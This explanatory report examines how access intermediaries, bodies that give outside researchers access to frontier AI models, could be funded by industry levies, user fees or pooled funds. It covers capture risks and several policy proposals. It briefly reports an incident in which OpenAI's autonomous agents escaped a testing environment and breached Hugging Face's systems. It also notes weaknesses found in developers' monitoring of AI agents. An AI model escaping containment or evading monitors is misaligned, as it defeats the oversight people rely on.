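# Industry levies and user fees as funding for AI model access intermediaries

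## What access intermediaries do and who pays for them now

An access intermediary is a body that receives access to frontier developers' models and passes it on, under conditions, to outside researchers or evaluators. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. An intermediary needs money for staff, secure computers and lawyers, which could come from a levy or a user fee. A levy is a compulsory charge that the law places on an industry and reserves for a stated purpose. A user fee is a charge for a particular service, like the fee a drug company pays when it applies for approval. Such charges have funded regulators of medicines, auditors and securities firms for years. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether frontier developers should pay for access intermediaries in the same way.

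### Why researchers need a go-between

Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning the developer keeps them on its own servers and lets outsiders send text and read the replies through a chat product or an API (a paid connection that lets other software query the model). That is enough for much research, but not for testing a model before release, retraining it on new examples, or reading its activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) call ordinary access black-box, partial access to the internals grey-box, and full access, including retraining, white-box. Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed the literature and interviewed AI researchers for *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*. They found that limited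 access often restricts what researchers can do, and that the access they need varies greatly by field.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the model's internals the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. For measuring how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, extra queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to the internals. For catching a developer that reports a false answer in place of the model's real one, access to the internals was decisive. An intermediary could therefore sometimes spend money on computing instead of seeking deeper access. But the auditors were tiny and these two tasks used toy models, so the results don't establish how much computing would make up for shallower access in a real audit.

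Developers currently decide who gets access to their models. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) examined six companies and concluded that the companies act as gatekeepers and can favour research that fits their priorities or threatens them less commercially. OpenAI acknowledged that the outsiders who tested GPT-4 before release were disproportionately English-speaking academics from the United States, Canada and Britain. Midjourney, an image-generation company, closed several paid accounts of researchers who were testing whether its model reproduced copyrighted material, and gave no refund.

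The developers also have good reasons for caution. Charnock and colleagues explain that an outsider who sees the probabilities behind a model's words can work out details of its architecture, and one who can probe the safety filters learns how to get round them. An evaluator who works with several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. But the firm that weighs these risks also has a stake in what the researcher might find. An intermediary would protect the developer's secrets while someone other than the developer picked the researcher.

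Without an access intermediary, the terms of access depend on what the developer will agree to, even after a serious incident. In one such incident, OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation, in which three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

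### The work, step by step, and what it costs

Harrington and Vermeulen propose an independent body that would vet researchers, hand out subsidized API credits and authorize access to models, data and internal documents. This body would also have to keep secrets, and the best guide to that work is METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. METR runs its own tests and does not share its access with others, but it holds unreleased models in confidence, so its precautions would also suit an intermediary. An intermediary would need them for both its own staff and every researcher it let in.

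An intermediary's work starts with a contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers who grant non-public access usually do so through bespoke agreements whose terms the public rarely sees. The paperwork includes non-disclosure agreements, engagement letters and rules about what the outsider may do to the model. An intermediary should save on legal fees, since it could negotiate once with each developer on behalf of many researchers.

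Intermediaries then vet applicants. In one scheme that Harrington and Vermeulen discuss, a review board receives each applicant's research goals, the access requested and an ethics statement, and recommends projects to the developer, which makes the final decision. They contrast it with the European Union's Digital Services Act, under which a large online platform can refuse an approved researcher only if it lacks the data or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or confidential information. Both approaches need reviewers with expertise in biosecurity, cybersecurity, social science and many other fields, and Harrington and Vermeulen think such people are scarce enough that the body would probably have to be part of an existing institution. Thin staffing soon affects applicants. In 2024 OpenAI took four to six weeks to review applications to its researcher programme and did not reply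 to unsuccessful applicants.

Approved projects need different amounts of computing. A modest study can run on a small grant of credits, while an automated evaluation samples a model thousands of times. The *Support us* page of Epoch AI, an AI research institute, lists a $600,000 grant in July 2026 for its compute budget alone. Research on a model's internals adds a cost that credits do not cover, because the developer has to build an interface that exposes activations without letting anyone copy the model.

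Keeping confidential information secure is probably an intermediary's largest fixed cost. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), staff go through background checks and one-to-one training with mock questioning. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, and only the people evaluating it can see its outputs. Logins work only from approved devices, a central system monitors the logs for signs of intrusion, and security testing and audits take place at least once a year. Even so, METR disclosed in August 2026 that someone had stolen a key to public models and that attackers had later probed its infrastructure, though it believed that no sensitive information had leaked. An intermediary serving dozens of universities would have more access points to secure.

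Charnock and colleagues list several forms of supervision, such as accounts that expire automatically, records of which files a visitor opened, escorts and on-site reading rooms. Harrington and Vermeulen describe a remote method in which the researcher writes test code against a mock model, the developer runs it on the real one, and only the results come back. This protects secrets well but moves much of the labour to the developer. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported talks about two ideas from developers, which were to have company employees watch outside evaluators at work and to bar an evaluator placed at one company from working at another at the same time. The second condition would be awkward for an intermediary, whose usefulness depends on working with several developers at once.

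The last task is publication review, in which someone checks a manuscript for trade secrets and dangerous detail. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". Yet two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Another person with knowledge of past dealings said that information a company regards as intellectual property can also be information a reader needs to judge a model's risk. An intermediary would need senior staff and lawyers to settle such disputes, and rules on whose position prevails when the two sides cannot agree.

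The budgets of similar organizations are the nearest guide to an intermediary's total costs. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, set out to raise $13 million for 14 staff over two years. That is about $460,000 per person per year, including overheads, for a think tank that conducts no audits. At the same rate, an intermediary with twenty employees would need over $9 million a year before it bought much secure computing. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) stated that each of three main lines of work could use around $5 million in 2026. Salaries drive these figures. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR has to compete directly with AI companies for researchers, and that fundraising limits its hiring as the companies' pay rises sharply.

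### Where the money comes from today

Philanthropy pays for most of this kind of work outside government. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation. Epoch AI lists $8.5 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in April 2025 and a further $22.7 million in October 2026. AVERI had raised $7.5 million by January 2026, some of it from current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. Gifts also raise questions about independence. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good.

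Government money reaches outside researchers in smaller amounts and by several routes. The UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests frontier models, is one of METR's funders, and METR earns a small part of its income from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource pilot, a publicly funded programme, allocates computing and API credits to researchers who apply through the National Science Foundation. Companies donated much of these credits. Harrington and Vermeulen found that by 2024 Microsoft had given $20 million in computing credits and OpenAI $1.25 million in API credits for work on safety, evaluation and social effects, while Anthropic had given credits that researchers could not use for model safety research. The pilot is perhaps the closest existing thing to an access intermediary, since a public body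 chooses the researchers and developers supply the credits.

Some writers would rather build on publicly funded institutes than on developers' money, but public funding does not guarantee independence either. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that staff at the US government's AI centre, a division of the Commerce Department now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were reporting informally to the White House.

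Developers mostly contribute model access, computing credits or staff time rather than money. In 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Inflection ran programmes through which researchers could apply for subsidized access. Anthropic's programme gave $1,000 in credits but did not exempt researchers from the company's usage policy or let them retrain the model. These restrictions rule out much safety research.

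In Europe, free access has become closer to an obligation. Developers can sign and follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a way to comply with the AI Act. Kahn reported that the Code requires developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" to give external evaluators free access for testing. The Code also calls for "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues note that it does not specify what that means. They suggest three levels, from black-box querying with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. Because the Code leaves the term undefined, a signatory could offer free but limited access. Free access also does not cover an evaluator's larger costs, such as salaries and computer security.

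The main example of developers pooling cash is the AI Safety Fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, set it up in October 2023 with several philanthropic partners, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page puts the fund's size at over $10 million. In the latest round, 11 projects chosen from more than 100 proposals shared over $5 million, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* of December 2025. The fund gives research grants but does not arrange access to models.

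The Meridian Institute, an independent organization, ran the fund at first and stood between the companies and the grantees. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum, the companies' own association, took over management. Nothing suggests that the developers wanted this or that grants have since gone to friendlier projects. Still, the change shows that an intermediary's independence can depend on one contractor staying in business. The fund is also small, since Coefficient Giving's October 2026 grant to Epoch AI was about twice the size the Forum reports for the whole fund.

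METR says on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. AVERI accepts such donations from non-executives, so organizations with similar aims disagree about which industry-linked money is acceptable. METR does use what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers, tokens being the units in which developers meter model use. Free tokens are less of a risk to independence than cash because they cost a developer far less than their list price and cannot pay salaries, but they are still a benefit that the developer can withdraw.

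### Ways to pay, and what counts as capture

| Way to pay | What it is | Who can cut it |
|---|---|---|
| Levy | A compulsory charge on an industry, set by law, with the proceeds reserved for a stated purpose | The legislature, by changing the law |
| User fee | A charge for a particular service or review | Whoever sets the fee, and the payers if they apply less often |
| Member assessment | A charge that a membership body collects from its member firms, where membership may be compulsory | The body's board or its government supervisor, and the members if they are free to leave |
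| Direct payment | The firm under examination chooses its examiner and pays it | The firm |
| Appropriation | Money that a legislature votes out of general taxation | The legislature, often yearly |
| Gift | Money from a foundation, person or company with no legal duty to give | The donor |

None of the organizations described above relies on a levy, a user fee or a member assessment. They depend on donations, with some public money and substantial in-kind support. A pooled fund, in which one body collects money from many payers and decides who receives it, is a way of holding money, so it can be combined with several of the funding sources in the table. Some advocates of a compulsory levy want to pair it with a pooled fund.

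The worry behind all these choices is capture, in which a public-interest body gradually comes to favour the interests of the industry it deals with. The evidence for capture is a pattern of decisions that the body's stated purpose does not explain. A single decision that pleases a developer is not evidence, because the developer may have been right. Industry influence can produce such a pattern through money, information, staff or access.

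Money is the most familiar source of influence. An examiner that needs next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and a firm that can choose its examiner has a reason to look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and explore payment models that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Developers can influence even a well-funded examiner through information. An examiner that learns most of what it knows from the developer will tend to see problems as the developer frames them, and redactions further limit what it can see. Staff are also open to influence when they expect their next job to be at a company they now examine. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for staff moving in either direction between auditors and the companies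 they audit.

Influence through access matters most for an intermediary, because its purpose is to provide access. A developer that dislikes an intermediary's choices can delay access to its next model, offer a more limited interface or decline to renew the agreement. The UK institute is publicly funded, but Harrington and Vermeulen record that in 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all released new models without giving it access beforehand. METR takes no company money, but it also works within limits that developers set. It has still published unwelcome findings, including weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. Outsiders can read those reports but cannot know which tests METR would have run with a legal right of access to the models. A levy could guarantee an intermediary's budget, but without that right the intermediary would still need each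 developer's consent before it could provide access to others.

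## The case for a compulsory levy paid into a common fund

Supporters of a levy argue that a secure budget is worth having even before anyone settles how access will work. They say developers create the need for outside study, so the law should make them pay for it, which would also keep them from withdrawing money when they dislike a result. They want the money to go into a common fund so that no developer can choose who receives its share. Writers have mostly made this case for evaluators and regulators, but much of it also applies to access intermediaries.

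### Why developers should pay, and why by law

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies should pay for outside checks because they introduce the risks and profit from the products. It cites a 1983 analysis by the economist Steven Shavell, in which firms doing risky work know more about the risks than outsiders do but may spend too little on understanding or reducing them. The paper is about licensed verifiers, private organizations that a government approves to check developers' safety practices. The argument applies at least as well to an access intermediary, because a developer that keeps its model closed also creates the barrier that researchers need help to cross. Much of an intermediary's budget would go towards protecting the developer's secrets, through lawyers,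 vetting and secure computers.

This reasoning is weaker for some of the research an intermediary would support. A study of how people use chatbots, or of how neural networks represent grammar, may have little to do with any danger the developer created, and taxpayers fund comparable work in other fields. The case for charging developers is therefore stronger for an intermediary's running costs and for safety research than for all the research it supports.

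The case for a compulsory levy rests on how easily a voluntary donor can stop giving. Suppose a developer donates a fifth of an intermediary's budget, and a researcher then publishes evidence that the developer's safety filters fail. The developer can decline to renew the donation without giving a reason. The intermediary's staff may foresee this and steer towards safer topics long before anyone makes a threat. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar pressure on today's evaluators, who may avoid findings that could lose them access to the next model. Under a levy, the developer would owe the same amount whatever the researcher published.

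A company can voluntarily make its donation harder to withdraw. Meta, for example, funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million over six years. Kalkar and colleagues note that the trust, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts, but that the board still depends on Meta for further money. A trust like this protects an organization from a donor's anger only until the money runs out, whereas no single company decides whether a levy continues.

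Requiring all the large developers to pay also removes the advantage one could gain over its competitors by refusing. If payment is voluntary, a developer that refuses to contribute saves money and still benefits from any public trust the others' contributions create.

But compulsion would do little for independence if each developer could still choose whom to pay. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual outside audits from 2028. That requirement guarantees work for auditors but does not stop a developer from choosing a lenient one. With a common fund, developers no longer choose who receives their money, so they cannot punish a researcher by moving it elsewhere, and a researcher gains nothing by pleasing one developer.

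### The AI Assessment Fund

The most specific plan for pooling developers' money is the AI Assessment Fund, which Koivula and Tlaie (2025) set out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Their inspiration is German boiler inspection. After a steam boiler explosion killed one person at a brewery in 1865, more than twenty entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect boilers. That association was the start of the TÜV organizations, which now inspect products from vehicles to medical devices.

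Under the plan, frontier developers would pay into one fund, and the fund would select and pay the organizations that assess their models. Koivula and Tlaie suggest a contribution of 0.05% of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, meaning what it spends on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. They put this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, since top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion:

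- 0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million
- 0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

The multiplication is right, but the rate applies to spending on general-purpose AI, while the range appears to cover the companies' total capital spending. If only half of the $19 billion went to general-purpose AI, the contribution would fall to $4.75 million. The choice of base also matters because a developer that rented its computers would record less capital spending than one that bought them. Koivula and Tlaie do not state how often companies would pay, but they compare the sums with the audit fees of large US companies, which suggests a yearly contribution.

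Even the lower sums are large compared with what exists today. At AVERI's budgeted cost per employee, $9.5 million would pay for about twenty people, enough for a small access intermediary. A single $50 million contribution would be several times larger than the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. Two companies, one at each end of the range, would together contribute $59.5 million, still less than the £66 million that Brundage and colleagues give as the annual funding of the UK's AI Security Institute.

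The 0.05% rate is low compared with what some scientists have requested. Insurance Journal's *Governments and Firms Should Spend More on AI Safety, Say Top Researchers* (2023) reported that a group including three Turing Award winners wanted companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research and development funding on safety and ethical use. That share is more than 600 times the levy rate, although it applies to research funding and the levy applies to capital spending.

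Koivula and Tlaie add several safeguards. An independent non-profit would run the fund with input from industry and civil society. This arrangement would also ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling money. Assessors would need a record of testing AI systems and strong internal security. An assessor that worked with a single company would rotate away after a set period, as auditors of UK-listed companies must. Assessors could report attempted interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

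Most of this would carry over to an access intermediary, but rotation would have to work differently. There may be only one intermediary, and it works with every developer at once, so the sensible equivalent is to rotate the employees who handle each developer.

Koivula and Tlaie propose pooled contributions rather than a tax, which makes sanctions the weak point of their plan. The Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and provide the first money, and philanthropists could add more. A company facing a penalty for retaliation could leave, and a heavier penalty would give it more reason to do so. The plan's precedent for independent management, the Meridian Institute's running of the AI Safety Fund, was already ending when their article appeared. Under a levy, a developer that disliked the administrator would still have to pay.

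### Who has called for a compulsory charge

Early proposals stopped short of a levy. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended a task force to research how to conduct and fund outside audits of AI systems. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (December 2023), a British discussion paper on what AI oversight could learn from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), called for "mandatory industry fees" to keep regulators and outside evaluators independent. Developers above a threshold, such as a level of annual turnover, would pay part of a regulator's costs. The institute wanted funding that was stable and protected from political decisions or changes of priority, so its argument counts against appropriations as much as gifts. It also recommended giving evaluators and civil society access to models, but as a separate principle, not as something the fees would pay for.

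Others have proposed taxes with broader aims. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Eyal and Arbel, 2025) argues that tax policy could encourage safer systems because investment in safety remains "anemic". Two posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, come closer to a levy for research. *Data Taxation* proposes a tax on training data, mainly to slow progress towards more general AI, with some of the proceeds available for safety research. *Reducing profit motivations in AI development* suggests that new taxes on AI companies could directly fund non-profit safety work. Neither post proposes an intermediary, and a tax meant to slow an industry is a poor basis for a stable budget because it raises less money the better it works.

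Brundage and colleagues list industry-wide levies, payment by insurers, and funding pools run by regulators among the alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors. They think even a small levy could greatly expand AI auditing, which is plausible given their estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on dedicated safety evaluation of frontier AI. But they recommend no payment model, because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform.

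New York has already enacted a compulsory charge on large AI developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties and must pay "in pro rata shares" for the cost of administering the act. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without paying. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

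The charge is a narrow levy that pays for a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, not for outside research. As of September, the office had only just made its first full-time hire (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), so the first bills may be modest. By mid-November it had opened registration for large developers (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

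No one appears to have proposed a compulsory levy specifically for access intermediaries. The closest proposal is the fund that Kalkar and colleagues designed for licensed verifiers, which would spend a small part of its money on improving access to information.

### How a compulsory fund would work

Kalkar and colleagues want legislation that compels companies to pay in advance and lets the fund pursue those that do not. Fees would depend on the expected work, including the complexity of the assessment and the access it needs, and would be scaled to company size. A separate administrator, with no companies or verifiers involved in its governance, would collect the money. A publicly accountable body would approve the administrator's budget and fees, an arrangement borrowed from the US overseer of company auditors. Independent auditors would check the administrator's accounts every year.

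The administrator would divide the money among five accounts. The largest would pay for the assessments. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests and responses to incidents, and neither the companies nor the original verifier could veto that work. A third account would offer open, time-limited grants for shared methods, training, new entrants and better access to information. The other two would cover public reporting and administration.

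Verifiers would bid for each assessment by submitting a plan. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would first judge each bid's expertise, staffing and security, then compare prices only among the bids that passed. The developer could object if it documented a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but could not choose its verifier. Payment would follow milestones, such as delivery of the evidence, and would not depend on whether the result was favourable or how many failures the verifier found. The payment terms would therefore not reward verifiers for hiding or exaggerating failures.

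An access intermediary would need a different arrangement from a verifier, which answers questions set by others. Researchers usually choose their own questions, and exploratory work may not reach its milestones on time. The intermediary would therefore need a steady core budget for staff and secure computing, with research grants on top. Developers could keep the right to object to a particular researcher on documented security grounds.

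The administrator in Kalkar and colleagues' design would not see the verifiers' findings, because it needs to know only whether they finished the work. This separation would transfer especially well to model access. An intermediary that reviews manuscripts for trade secrets has to see researchers' findings, so it would be safer for a separate body to hold the levy money and award the grants. That way, the people who know which papers will embarrass a developer would not decide who gets funded.

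### Objections and replies

Koivula and Tlaie accept that money does not by itself produce access. Supporters of a levy can reply that a secure budget improves an intermediary's bargaining position, because a body that does not need a developer's money can publicly report that the developer refused access.

Kalkar and colleagues would go further and require companies to share information, with an independent arbitrator to settle disputes. They would also let a verifier report that it had too little evidence, so that a company could not pass by withholding information. This option would help an intermediary less, because an intermediary does not issue passes. An intermediary would need both funding and access rights to do its work, and a legislature willing to compel payment could compel access in the same law. Whether the two should be tied together is a separate dispute.

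End users may also bear the cost. Kalkar and colleagues want developers to pay instead, but a law can only determine who sends the money, and developers may recover it through higher prices. This matters little at the rates under discussion, since $50 million spread over 100 million customers is 50 cents each.

The risk to smaller developers is more serious, because a flat fee takes a larger share of a small company's income. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that high compliance costs could benefit large existing companies, and points to the European Medicines Agency's reduced fees for smaller firms. New York's revenue threshold avoids most of this problem by exempting smaller developers from the charge. By contrast, Kalkar and colleagues would eventually collect from companies that only use AI, which would bring in many smaller payers with no control over access to the underlying models.

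A common fund also gives one administrator control over funding decisions. Researchers whom the administrator repeatedly turns down might have nowhere else to apply, especially if foundations conclude that the levy has solved the problem and stop giving. Fixed terms, published rules and grants for new entrants would reduce this danger, and keeping some philanthropic money outside the fund would reduce it further.

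The hardest objection is political. Developers can lobby over the rate, and a body that depends on their payments may come to worry about keeping their goodwill as a group. In its January 2024 list of insights on an "FDA for AI", the AI Now Institute (2024), a policy research group, warned that a funding model can leave a regulator "beholden to industry motives". In August it added that relying on corporate fees for testing and evaluation raises real ethical concerns. The Ada Lovelace Institute called for mandatory fees in 2023, but a later report from the institute notes that levies could increase industry's leverage over regulators as well as bring in new money, according to *Rethinking the UK's approach to AI regulation*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

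Supporters reply that a levy at least moves the pressure away from individual researchers. A developer would have to persuade a legislature to cut the whole fund, which is slower and more visible than declining to renew a gift. A rate linked to spending, as in the AI Assessment Fund, would avoid an annual argument over the fund's budget, and a reserve would keep it running during a dispute. These protections would be weaker here because the few companies paying the levy could coordinate easily.

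Developers will not necessarily oppose every levy. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Mistral's CEO Proposes a European Revenue Levy on AI to Compensate Creators* relays an AFP report that the head of Mistral, a French developer, suggested charging 1.0% to 1.5% of revenue from AI model sales in Europe. The money would support cultural industries, and developers facing copyright lawsuits would gain legal certainty. Companies might accept a levy for research on similar terms, but what they received in return would need as much scrutiny as the rate.

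New York's experience suggests that the purpose of a charge can be as contested as its size. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that earlier versions of the bill did not contain the pro rata charge. The bill as introduced required large developers to retain outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement by amendment. Developers ended up paying for a state office without having to retain outside auditors, though MultiState does not establish that lobbying caused the addition of the charge or the removal of the audit requirement.

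## The case for bodies that developers fund and help to run

Under a levy, developers would pay but have no say in how the money was spent. Other proposals would have them both fund outside checks and help run them, because developers have the money and many of the people who understand the models best. One version is a self-regulatory organization, a private body that writes and enforces an industry's rules, with funding from the industry and supervision by the government. Another is a market of licensed verifiers, in which each developer hires its own. Both are plans for testing and auditing models, so an access intermediary would fit into them only with some changes.

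### Hassabis's standards body

The best-known plan is *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026 by Demis Hassabis, a co-founder and the chief executive of Google DeepMind. It calls on the United States to create a "Standards Body" for the most capable models. Hassabis based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates US brokerage firms, is funded by the industry and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

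Hassabis wrote that the funding would have to be substantial and would "likely mostly come from industry". It would pay for first-rate technical staff and enough computing power to test models on a large scale. He did not say how much money would be needed, how the cost would be divided, or who would approve the budget.

He was also brief about the board. The essay mentions seats for independent technical experts and for representatives of open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports from an interview that he wants a majority of independent members, alongside industry and government representatives. This matters because the essay alone would allow a board controlled by developers.

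The body would choose a set of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier-class. The rules could also cover foreign and open models, while start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. Developers would share each new frontier model up to 30 days before release. The body would then check it for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. It would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security.

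Sharing would be voluntary at first, and Hassabis expects the prestige of the "Frontier Lab" label to draw developers in. At this stage a developer could leave and keep selling, so its payments would be about as easy to withdraw as a gift. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the US market. This would make the funding more secure if the body could refuse to test a model whose developer had not paid, because a developer that left would then lose its American customers.

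Hassabis also proposes that the body consult developers on its first evaluations and update the tests perhaps every quarter. Eventually it would build its own held-out tests, which developers could not see in advance and so could not train their models to pass. It would need its own experts and computers to do this, and Hassabis wants developers to pay for most of both.

### From a Treasury plan to voluntary audits

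The plan came out when developers wanted the government to be more predictable. In June, US export controls had led Anthropic to temporarily disable its two strongest models, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. OpenAI had agreed to launch its next model only to partners the government had vetted.

The idea quickly gained support. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful". Elon Musk thought it a good starting point for discussion. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who usually opposes regulation of technology, preferred it to direct government control.

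Within a week, Claims Journal published a Bloomberg report, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), on a similar plan inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. The proposal would give AI companies and Wall Street firms a larger part in setting safety standards. It was unclear how the regulator would be funded.

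Kahn explains that the SEC would supervise AI developers because it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations and oversee them. Giving another department that role would probably take an act of Congress. The SEC may still seem an odd choice, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately held at the time.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published that July, three policy fellows wrote that the industry and the administration could soon converge on a FINRA-style regulator. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had internally circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organization for the companies with the most advanced models, but that the order had then stalled.

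President Trump's remarks in September suggested he did not want a new regulator. On 13 September he acknowledged that some regulation was needed but gave no specifics, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* then quoted him as saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT".

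On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan built around internal controls and independent audits, with no announced means of enforcement. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) quoted the president praising the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Trump was also considering a ten-member board to oversee the industry, according to James's *Trump Swats Down AI Regulation, Urges ‘Tremendous Self-Policing’ Among ‘Super Intelligence’ Companies* (2026).

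Since then a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has led the work. It adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That period ends in mid-February 2027. At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a report on AI risk but did not discuss new laws or rules (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

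In December, the accord's six signatories agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place a month later, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors' work itself has no deadline. Hassabis had told Axios that he wanted his body running before the end of the year. By then, the companies will instead have arrangements to pay auditors directly. The published deadlines do not require them to pool the money or let anyone else choose the auditors.

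### Verifiers that developers hire

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed a regulated market for such examiners before Hassabis's essay. In what they called regulatory markets, a government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. Competition would reward regulators that found better or cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that let companies fall short of the required outcomes.

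Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the Trump White House on AI, suggested a voluntary form that he called private governance. A developer that met the standards of an approved private body would gain protection from some lawsuits. California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, offered developers a similar exchange, and Fathom, a nonprofit, has promoted independent verification organizations to lawmakers.

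Developers would pay under Hadfield and Clark's design because the law requires it, and under Ball's because they get legal protection in return. If courts seldom hold developers liable for what their models do, that protection is worth little, and so is the verifier's certificate. Ball's design could give developers even less reason to fund an access intermediary, because admitting a critical researcher does not obviously make a developer safer from lawsuits and may give evidence to the people suing it.

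### The FRONTIER Act's rules on pay

The most detailed federal text is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026. It would require two kinds of outside check, depending on the developer's size.

| | Compliance auditor | Licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
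| Question | Has the developer followed its own published safety framework? | Are the framework and the developer's other precautions adequate against catastrophic risk? |
| Who hires the examiner | The developer | The developer, from organizations that the Commerce Department has licensed |
| Frequency | Every year | A report at least every six months |
| Rule on pay | Pay may not depend on the result | No equivalent clause; Commerce must write rules on conflicts of interest and funding |

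Under the rule for compliance auditors, a developer may pay its auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the findings, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. This rules out a bonus for a clean report. The developer can still hire a different auditor the following year, so the auditor still has an incentive to be lenient. Other industries have produced good evidence on how much this matters in practice.

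The section on verifiers relies on licensing and does not repeat the ban on result-dependent pay, which is surprising because verifiers have the more sensitive job. An applicant would have to show its independence from the AI industry and report its funding sources and how it earns its revenue. Commerce would revoke the licence if a change compromised that independence. It would also do so if a model the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

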